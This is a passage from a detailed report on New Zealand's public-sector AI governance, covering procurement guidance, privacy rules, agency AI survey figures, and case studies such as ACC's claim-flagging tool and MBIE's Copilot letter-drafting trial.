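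In an ordinary tender, the agency writes a specification and suppliers bid against it. This works badly when the agency doesn't yet know what the technology can do, so the GCDO suggests more interactive methods. In a competitive dialogue, the agency discusses possible solutions with selected suppliers before they make final bids. Lean agile procurement brings staff and suppliers together in short workshops to develop a solution, and "procurement in a day" fits much of the selection into one day. The Government Procurement Rules still apply. The GCDO links to seven outside guides on buying AI but, like the leads in 2023, provides no model contract clauses.

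Cabinet has since given the GCDO a larger role in buying technology. *Driving down the cost of digital in government* (Government Chief Digital Officer, September 2025) records that the GCDO will lead digital investment and procurement decisions for most agencies and Crown entities. Myles Ward, the deputy GCDO, described this as "coordination, not command and control" in an interview for *Inside NZ's multi-billion dollar govt procurement changes* (Wright, 2025). Agencies would have fewer choices for common products and keep more control over specialist ones. A meeting-notes tool would probably count as common, and software that flags events in fishing-boat footage as specialist.

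The Government Chief Digital Officer's *Digital investment and procurement principles* go further, requiring that agencies making a digital investment or purchase "must adhere" to the GCDO's guidance. Read literally, this means an agency that buys an AI system must follow advice that it could ignore if its staff used a free one. But adhering to a recommendation may mean little more than considering it. The principles are also a framework for assessing budget bids, which could give them practical force, although the July 2026 review found that the GDDA had little influence over funding.

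Two of the principles conflict when an agency buys generative AI. Agencies must use proven off-the-shelf products where possible, but they must also avoid dependence on any single vendor. The easiest product to buy is often an assistant from the company that already supplies the agency's office software, and buying it increases the agency's dependence on that vendor.

### The Marketplace and supplier agreements

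The government's Marketplace is an online catalogue of digital products and services. According to Digital.govt.nz, anyone can browse it, but only an agency's designated staff can see all the prices and buy. The Government Chief Digital Officer plans to add AI categories, including one for training providers, and to negotiate strategic agreements with AI suppliers.

Neither plan had produced much by mid-2026. The Public Service Commission's *OIA 2026 0149 Information request regarding Ministerial advice on AI* (2026), a reply dated 29 June, describes the AI categories as still in development, with a list of approved suppliers to follow. No contracts or licence agreements existed specifically for AI products, but agencies could buy AI through general government-wide cloud agreements. The Commission held no documents on AI procurement, supplier selection or commercial partnerships. Internal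 Affairs may hold earlier papers, because the GDDA had joined the Commission only two months before the request.

The Marketplace was already in use. *Workday joins New Zealand government digital marketplace* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, joined in August. Suppliers increasingly build AI into such ordinary business software, so a separate AI category will cover only part of what agencies buy. The GDDA's restructuring may also delay the new categories.

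### A worked example

Suppose an analyst has 500 public submissions on a policy proposal that include names and home addresses, and wants a summary of the main arguments. The analyst first considers using a free public chatbot.

In the 2023 guidance, the leads strongly recommended keeping personal information out of external tools, so the submissions should not have been entered as received. Deleting the names and addresses would not have been enough, because the leads also advised against entering anything the agency would withhold under the Official Information Act. Someone would still have had to read the submissions for private details.

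The 2025 guidance is unclear about whether staff may put personal information into public AI systems. The privacy section calls for a "robust risk assessment" when staff consider doing so, which implies that they sometimes may. Yet in the scenario at the end of that section, an employee learns that they "must not upload or input any personal information". The ban could be the fictional agency's own policy, which the employee has just checked, but the Government Chief Digital Officer (GCDO) doesn't explain this. The section gives a better test elsewhere, saying that government information entered into a public system must already be public or be acceptable to make public. Few agencies would publish a list of 500 home addresses, so an analyst shouldn't upload one. Redacted submissions that the agency has already published would pass this test, though the GCDO warns that separate details can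 still identify people. For example, a submission from the only midwife in a small town could identify her even with her name removed.

The analyst then considers an enterprise tool. In 2023 the leads advised against this too, unless non-personal or synthetic data would not work and the agency had addressed all potential harms. A summary of arguments doesn't need names or addresses, so the analyst should have used redacted copies. If the text still contained personal stories that mattered to the arguments, the agency would still have struggled to show that it had addressed *all* potential harms.

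Under the 2025 guidance, the analyst can use the tool to summarise the submissions without proving that the personal information in them is necessary. The agency should already have accredited the tool, completed a privacy impact assessment and found out where the supplier processes the data. If iwi made submissions, the agency should also consider how to treat any Māori data in them. The Privacy Act is unlikely to prevent the summary, since the agency collected the submissions in order to consider them, but the supplier must not reuse them for its own purposes. Removing the addresses would still be sensible because they add nothing to the summary.

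The analyst must then check the result, because the tool might invent a popular argument or leave out one that only three people made. Reading a sample of submissions would probably reveal that a popular argument was invented, but the sample could easily miss the three submissions containing the omitted one. The GCDO doesn't suggest how much to check, and for a consultation the analyst may need to read most of the submissions anyway.

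### The case for a single manual

Bocacao and colleagues argued in their March 2026 white paper that government advice on AI had become too scattered. The 2025 guidance and the Algorithm Charter overlap heavily, yet each omits useful material that the other includes. Even the GCDO's documents are inconsistent, because the generative AI guidance follows the OECD's principles instead of the Framework's adapted versions. The guidance also leaves out the duties to explain decisions under the Official Information Act and to avoid discrimination under the Human Rights Act.

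The white paper's strongest evidence is that no algorithm impact assessment has been published. It found that agencies adopting AI tools had carried out only privacy impact assessments, which may not show whether a system is accurate or fair. Scattered guidance may not be the main cause of this gap, because the white paper also blames a lack of enforcement, and agencies could neglect a single manual just as easily. Frith Tweedie, the consultant who criticised the Framework at its launch, wrote the assessment toolkit and has since joined the GCDO's expert advisory panel on AI, which has no oversight powers.

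The white paper proposes a New Zealand Artificial Intelligence Manual, modelled on the information security manual. It would list controls for every system and others that depend on how an agency can test the technology. For example, an agency can check a model that sorts injury claims by comparing its results with past decisions, but people have to judge samples of a chatbot's answers. An agency that skipped a recommended control would have to record this and accept the risk. That would partly address the enforcement problem, because an auditor could ask to see the record.

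The manual would also cover older algorithms. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which miscalculated welfare debts, and a Dutch system that scored families for benefit fraud both did serious harm without generative AI. In New Zealand, the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), the state accident insurer, uses a statistical model to decide which claims to accept immediately. Bocacao works at ACC and praises its practice, so he isn't neutral about it, but he is right that such a model can matter more to the public than a tool for drafting memos.

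Other bodies have since added their own guidance. In May 2026 the Ministry for Regulation published "Responsible AI in action". CADE's *New Zealand issues AI guidance for regulators* describes it as practical steps for deciding where AI can help regulators without weakening legal accountability. The Office of the Ombudsman's *Ombudsman's office releases new guidance on official information and the use of AI* (2026) followed in October, after a rise in information requests and complaints written with AI. The Chief Ombudsman, John Allen, said agencies could use AI to find relevant information and propose redactions, but remained accountable for the decision. Using AI this way is sensible in a secure enterprise tool, though it means entering information that the 2023 leads wanted agencies to keep out.

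### The call for regulation

According to the white paper, existing law is sufficient for the government's own AI. People can ask for the reasons behind decisions about them, the Ombudsman can investigate, and courts can review whether an agency acted lawfully. Andrew Lensen, who co-wrote the white paper, had published an open letter with Christopher McGavin, Cassandra Mudgway and others in September 2025, calling on Parliament to regulate AI.

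The two positions are compatible, since Bocacao and colleagues support the call for explicit regulation of AI's wider harms and limit their own argument to government systems. The Official Information Act doesn't apply to ordinary private companies, so someone rejected by a bank's model cannot use the Act to demand reasons.

Even for government, existing rights mostly help people after a decision, and only if they know to complain, a weakness the white paper underrates. If a faulty model led an agency to underpay 2,000 people by a few dollars a week, most would never ask why. A law could require agencies to test such a model and publish the results before using it. Cabinet could achieve much the same for the public service by approving the proposed manual as a mandatory standard. That would probably be quicker than legislation, but a later Cabinet could withdraw the standard without going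 to Parliament.

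## How agencies have taken up AI

The government has surveyed its agencies about AI every year since 2023. The first survey covered agencies' uses and views of AI, according to the Government Chief Digital Officer's *Research — AI in the public service*. The Public Service Association's *Shaping the digital revolution in the public interest and for workers* reports that 65 per cent of agencies used AI and 85 per cent planned to. These figures probably come from the 2023 survey, because the share using AI was higher a year later. RNZ's *New Zealand public services reveal details about their AI use* (2025) reports that officials surveyed 50 agencies in July 2024 and that 37 of them, or 74 per cent, were using at least one type of AI.

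The results since 2024 also include counts of "use cases", which are individual applications of AI, planned or running, that agencies report. The totals below come from digital.govt.nz's *cross-agency AI survey* for 2024 and from the *cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)* from the Government Chief Digital Officer for 2025 and the Government Digital Delivery Agency for 2026.

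| Year | Organisations | Use cases | Cases per organisation | Operational cases | Operational share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 37 | 108 | 2.9 | 15 | 14% |
| 2025 | 70 | 272 | 3.9 | 55 | 20% |
| 2026 | 59 | 545 | 9.2 | 167 | 31% |

The set of organisations surveyed changed each year. The GCDO approached a wider range in 2025 than before, and in 2026 the GDDA surveyed the core agencies and a selection from the wider public sector. The core public service is the fairest comparison because the number of organisations reporting barely changed. In 2025, 44 organisations reported 207 cases, and in 2026, 42 reported 432. The average rose from 4.7 cases per organisation to 10.3, so the growth isn't just a result of surveying different organisations.

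dns.govt.nz's *cross-agency AI survey*, a summary of the 2026 results, describes a shift from experimentation to implementation. That is the right direction of travel, but 378 of the 545 cases were not yet operational.

A use case also has no fixed size. An assistant that thousands of staff use every day can count as one, and so can a program that a single scientist runs on one computer. An agency could split the same assistant into separate cases for meeting notes, summaries and letters, and its total would rise without any new software. The published summaries don't report how many systems went through a privacy impact assessment or have a senior official in charge. They measure activity, so an agency could add to the count while ignoring the guidance entirely.

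### Uses, benefits and barriers

Most of the reported uses are office work. In 2025 they included searching large sets of documents, summarising data, detecting anomalies and automating repetitive tasks. Only a small percentage served customers directly. By 2026 the most common areas were administration and digital functions, followed by communications, policy, project management and human resources. Generative AI was the most common technology in both years.

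Agencies mainly reported saving time and improving work for their employees. The Government Digital Delivery Agency says that more than half of the 2026 cases "directly or indirectly" support public-facing services. This is consistent with the earlier finding that few systems deal with the public, because "indirectly" could cover almost anything a department does.

The main barriers are still a lack of skills, concerns about security, and cost, but in 2026 agencies reported a significant fall in key barriers for the first time. The GDDA partly attributes the fall to leadership, guidance and training. The guidance may well have helped, but staff also had another year to get used to the tools, and the survey can't separate the two effects. The GDDA lists public acceptance, reliability and data sovereignty among the harder problems that remain, and more training won't settle whether people accept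 AI in settings such as a benefit office.

*The next phase of public sector AI* (Maghsoodi, August 2026) proposed that the survey also measure time saved, quality, fairness and the public's experience. Maghsoodi works for the consultancy KPMG, which has an interest in government AI projects, but the criticism is sound because the surveys list financial savings as a benefit without giving amounts.

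### The missing registers

The published results don't identify agencies, so people outside government can't use them to find out what a particular department runs. In *2025 cross-agency AI usage survey raw data*, Marcus (2026) asked Internal Affairs in March for the 2025 data broken down by agency, noting that officials had released an anonymised set for 2023. The department promised a reply by 1 April and asked only whether it could leave out email addresses, which Marcus accepted. In May the public page for the request still showed no data and its status was "unknown", so the department may have replied without the answer appearing there.

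Registers would fill this gap, but few agencies seem to have published one, although the 2025 guidance strongly recommends it. Maghsoodi was still urging large agencies to publish one by the end of 2026, listing each system's senior owner, risk level and assurance status.

Some agencies release the information on request. The Public Service Commission's *Information request regarding AI systems* lists each of the Commission's systems with its purpose, the problem it addresses, and its inputs and outputs, which is most of what a register entry needs. The Ministry for Regulation's *Approved AI tools use policies and risk assessments* (2025) names five approved tools, including Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini, and encloses the ministry's AI policy. An agency that can produce such a list for one requester could also publish it on its website and keep it current, since a list obtained last November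 is already a year old.

### Systems in use

RNZ's February 2025 report gives a better idea of the range of uses. Clinicians at Health New Zealand used AI to help estimate a patient's risk of dying after surgery. The Ministry for Primary Industries used it to find footage of people in recordings from fishing vessels and keep only that footage in high quality. At the Department of Conservation, a program called Alita labels the animals in pictures from trail cameras. In grassland, 80 or 90 per cent of the pictures can be empty, so Alita saves staff time even if it sometimes misidentifies an animal. A survey can count each of these systems as one use case, although a mistake about a surgical patient matters far more than a mislabelled animal.

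ACC, the state accident insurer, has used its model for accepting claims since 2018. A newer tool looks for people whose payments might stop. *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants for staff to consider* (Bradley, 2026) uses ACC's internal documents to describe how it works. A language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, reads medical notes, letters, scans and transcripts of conversations with case managers. In the trial, which began in October 2025, it sorted claims for sprains, strains and bruises into "suspend", "client on track" and "cannot assess". A case manager had 72 hours to review each claim marked "suspend" and could refer it to a clinical advisor.

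The first version of ACC's tool flagged about 80 per cent of claims, many of them wrongly. ACC settled on a third version that flagged about half. Clinical advisors recommended suspension in 23.5 per cent of cases with the tool, against about 15 per cent when staff chose the claims themselves. ACC found no unfairness by gender, age or ethnicity, but it had too few claims in some age bands to be sure.

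ACC says the tool makes no decisions or recommendations. Walton (2026), in *ACC defends AI assessment tool amid surge in claim suspensions*, reports that staff had reviewed about 2,100 flagged claims since the rollout in June and changed nothing in half of them. In the rest, they increased, modified or suspended people's entitlements, but ACC's Michael Frampton couldn't say how many claims had each outcome.

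Human review clearly has some effect, since staff took no action on half the claims. But on its form, ACC told case managers to explain "why you think incapacity is not related to the covered injury", which encourages them to argue for suspension. ACC also withheld the model's instructions, so claimants can't see what criteria it was given.

Critics have linked the tool to a rise in suspension letters, from 26,305 in 2024 to 68,147 in the first ten months of 2026. The tool can't explain much of the rise, because it led to changes in about 1,050 claims after June. ACC says it now also sends the letters when a medical certificate expires.

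Immigration New Zealand, which is part of MBIE, says it automates decisions without AI. It approved 6,766 employers to hire migrants in 2026 without a staff member checking the applications, according to News Wire's *Immigration New Zealand approved 6,766 employers to hire migrants this year* (2026), an AI-written summary of RNZ's reporting. That was 39 per cent of its accreditation decisions. A manager described the system as rules that sort applications by risk, which would probably put it outside the Framework's definition of AI, but a bad employer poses the same risk to migrants whether or not the system counts as AI. Indian Weekender's *Rogue immigration system approved visas by itself* (2026) reports that bugs in a new platform let it approve visas with no human involved.

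Police vetted Whisper, a speech-recognition model, for translating foreign-language recordings in a six-month test. Pennington (2026), in *Police say they're assessing how to use emerging technology*, reports that investigators also used it to transcribe English and to translate conversations in te reo Māori, both against the rules of the test. Some used unsecured tools such as Google Translate. Whisper sped up serious investigations, including one into a killing, and a detective inspector argued that tighter controls would "likely hinder its effectiveness". However, assessing a tool for one task gives little assurance about the other tasks busy staff find for it. By July 2025, police were building Whisper into their phone-search software, but it still had no operating procedures, audit controls or training materials.

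### Copilot at MBIE

MBIE is a large ministry that serves almost 20 ministerial portfolios. It also leads government procurement and drafted both the national AI strategy and the government's AI guidance for businesses, so it had more expertise than most agencies. Pennington (2026), in *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended*, reconstructs what the ministry did with AI from papers that it took more than 100 working days to release, five times as long as it should have.

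The PSA union says MBIE gave it a day's notice before switching on Microsoft's Copilot in May 2025. In a letter to Andrew Lensen, who co-wrote the white paper, MBIE (2025) confirms that staff working on the AI strategy received licences around then. Managers encouraged them to use Copilot to compare documents, generate ideas, summarise and rewrite.

A day left no time to consult anyone, though MBIE could argue that an optional assistant in existing software was too small a change to need the consultation that the Framework calls for. MBIE did better on guidance. It gave staff instructions for responsible use, based on its policy for acceptable use of IT and on the GCDO's advice.

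MBIE was not unusual in neglecting consultation. In April, RNZ (2025) reported on a PSA survey in which an overwhelming majority of members were dissatisfied with consultation, training and support on AI. Hostility to the technology doesn't fully explain their dissatisfaction, since more than half also thought AI could improve services.

From May 2025 to January 2026, the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) worked on a draft policy on responsible AI use, on the instruction of a new internal AI Council. Six units, including legal, ethics and privacy, contributed, much as the 2025 guidance recommends. MBIE consulted staff and the union from December to late January, over the summer holidays, and still received almost 90 submissions.

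The submissions raised concerns about how MBIE would assess risks, approve tools and train staff, and about "the lack of consideration" of Māori data sovereignty and the Treaty of Waitangi. An internal memo called the submissions useful. The PSA also proposed a legal clause to insert during bargaining. If agreed, the clause would bind the ministry in a way that an internal policy or the GCDO's guidance does not.

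In March 2026, MBIE stopped work on the policy so that it could "normalise" AI and manage it through its existing oversight of technology. It did not tell the staff who had commented, and the PSA said in December that it had "heard nothing since".

There is a reasonable case for MBIE's choice. Suppliers now put AI into ordinary office software, a separate policy can go out of date within months, and the rules on privacy, security and records apply anyway. The guidance isn't binding, so MBIE broke no rule by stopping. But technology oversight normally deals with whether a product is secure and worth buying, and is less suited to deciding when someone who writes to a minister should be told that AI drafted the reply, how someone can challenge a result, or who speaks for Māori whose data goes into a prompt. Staff had raised the Māori data question directly, and MBIE has not explained how it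 will deal with these questions through its existing oversight.

Other agencies completed an AI policy. The *PSC M365 Copilot Privacy Impact Assessment* summarises the Public Service Commission's policy, which allows staff to use only approved AI for their work. Te Puni Kōkiri, the Ministry of Māori Development, assessed Copilot's forerunner for privacy in February 2024 and had AI principles and a policy a year later. Both agencies are much smaller than MBIE, which makes writing a policy easier, though MBIE had already done most of that work.

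In March 2026, seven people at MBIE used Copilot to draft ministers' replies to letters from the public, and staff checked the drafts. *Assessing the use of CoPilot to enhance Ministerial processes* (Templer and Jackson) lists a team from Victoria University of Wellington and three MBIE staff, so the ministry helped evaluate its own trial.

The team found significant gains in efficiency, provided that MBIE controlled the process and people reviewed the letters. Copilot's drafts also contained made-up information, covered matters outside the minister's portfolio, used the wrong tone and left placeholders unfilled. Yet most staff accepted the first draft or made only minor edits. The team recognised this as a risk but thought the "current robust human review step" kept it low.

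That confidence is hard to reconcile with their own finding. Some drafts may have needed no changes, and seven people are too few to establish an error rate. But under the 2025 guidance, staff should never treat generated text as authoritative, and a reviewer who approves nearly everything provides little protection, however many human review steps the process includes. A better test would be to plant known errors in some drafts and count how many the reviewers catch.

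In other respects the trial followed the guidance well. It was small, people stayed in charge, and MBIE had someone record the faults. The team also recommended that new staff work without AI for their first six months, so that they learn the job before checking AI's work. But the PSA's national secretary, Fleur Fitzsimons, said nobody had told the union about the trial.

**AI agents (late 2026).** The team also recommended moving to AI agents, which carry out several steps with less direction. An agent would sort letters by complexity, find the relevant policy, choose a prompt and write a draft for a person to review. The team said MBIE should extend AI to "all common processes" within 12 to 24 months. It also wanted MBIE to consider agents for briefings and draft Cabinet papers.

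MBIE told RNZ that these were not its own recommendations and did not say whether it had accepted them. It confirmed early testing of agents on ministerial letters, which it described as separate work. Fitzsimons said MBIE had not brought the union into any planning to use AI more widely for Cabinet papers, briefings or policy advice.

Agents make the weakness in the trial more serious. A reviewer who sees only a finished letter may not notice that the agent retrieved last year's policy or classed a difficult complaint as routine. Maghsoodi recommends a separate assurance review before any agent goes live, covering what it can access, how staff can audit and reverse its actions, and where people must approve them. MBIE could commission this review now, without waiting for the GCDO's promised assurance model.

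### The plan to cut 8,700 jobs

In May 2026 the finance minister, Nicola Willis, announced that the core public service would lose 8,700 roles by 2029. The target was 55,000 staff, or about 1 per cent of the population. She criticised the service's "dangerously slow take-up of digital and AI technologies".

Papers obtained by RNZ show that officials had been working towards 60,000 when their minister, Paul Goldsmith, told them to treat 55,000 as a starting point. They replied that this could increase the risks to performance and suggested taking until 2031. Roche, the Public Service Commissioner, backed 2029 instead and said he was open to an even lower number. He wrote that the cut would need a "much [more] aggressive/targeted approach to AI" and a "higher risk tolerance" from ministers and chief executives. He expected the result to be a simpler, more digital public service that cost less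 and served people better.

Roche's argument is somewhat persuasive. If agencies keep every existing job and process, AI may add cost without saving anything, and a firm target gives chief executives a reason to change how they work. But the papers contain little detailed modelling of the savings or the cost of the extra AI. In 2024 the Public Service Commission's *Supporting AI uptake in the public service* reported that agencies' small pilots gave too little confidence that AI would produce savings at scale. The tools have improved a lot since then, so that judgement may be out of date. The government still needed a new estimate, which a seven-person trial of letter-writing can't provide, before it relied on AI to replace thousands of people.

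The PSA accepts that AI can make public servants more productive. In the PSA's *Government Cuts* (2026), Fitzsimons objected that no country had evidence of AI replacing public servants on this scale. The PSA's *Poll* (2026) found that 53 per cent of New Zealanders rejected the plan to replace some of the workers with AI. The union commissioned the poll and released it while launching a campaign to change the government, so the result deserves some caution.

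In November 2025 officials advised that even a cut to 57,400 would be the largest since the reforms of the early 1990s and would endanger front-line services. They said a cap on staff numbers alone could lower the quality of services and cause regulatory failures. Ministers had promised to spare the front line and cut the back office, including policy analysts, lawyers and IT staff. The Commission warned that many of these people support front-line services indirectly, and that cutting their jobs carelessly could slow the uptake of new technology. Agencies would also rely on these staff to assess AI systems and catch errors in draft letters.
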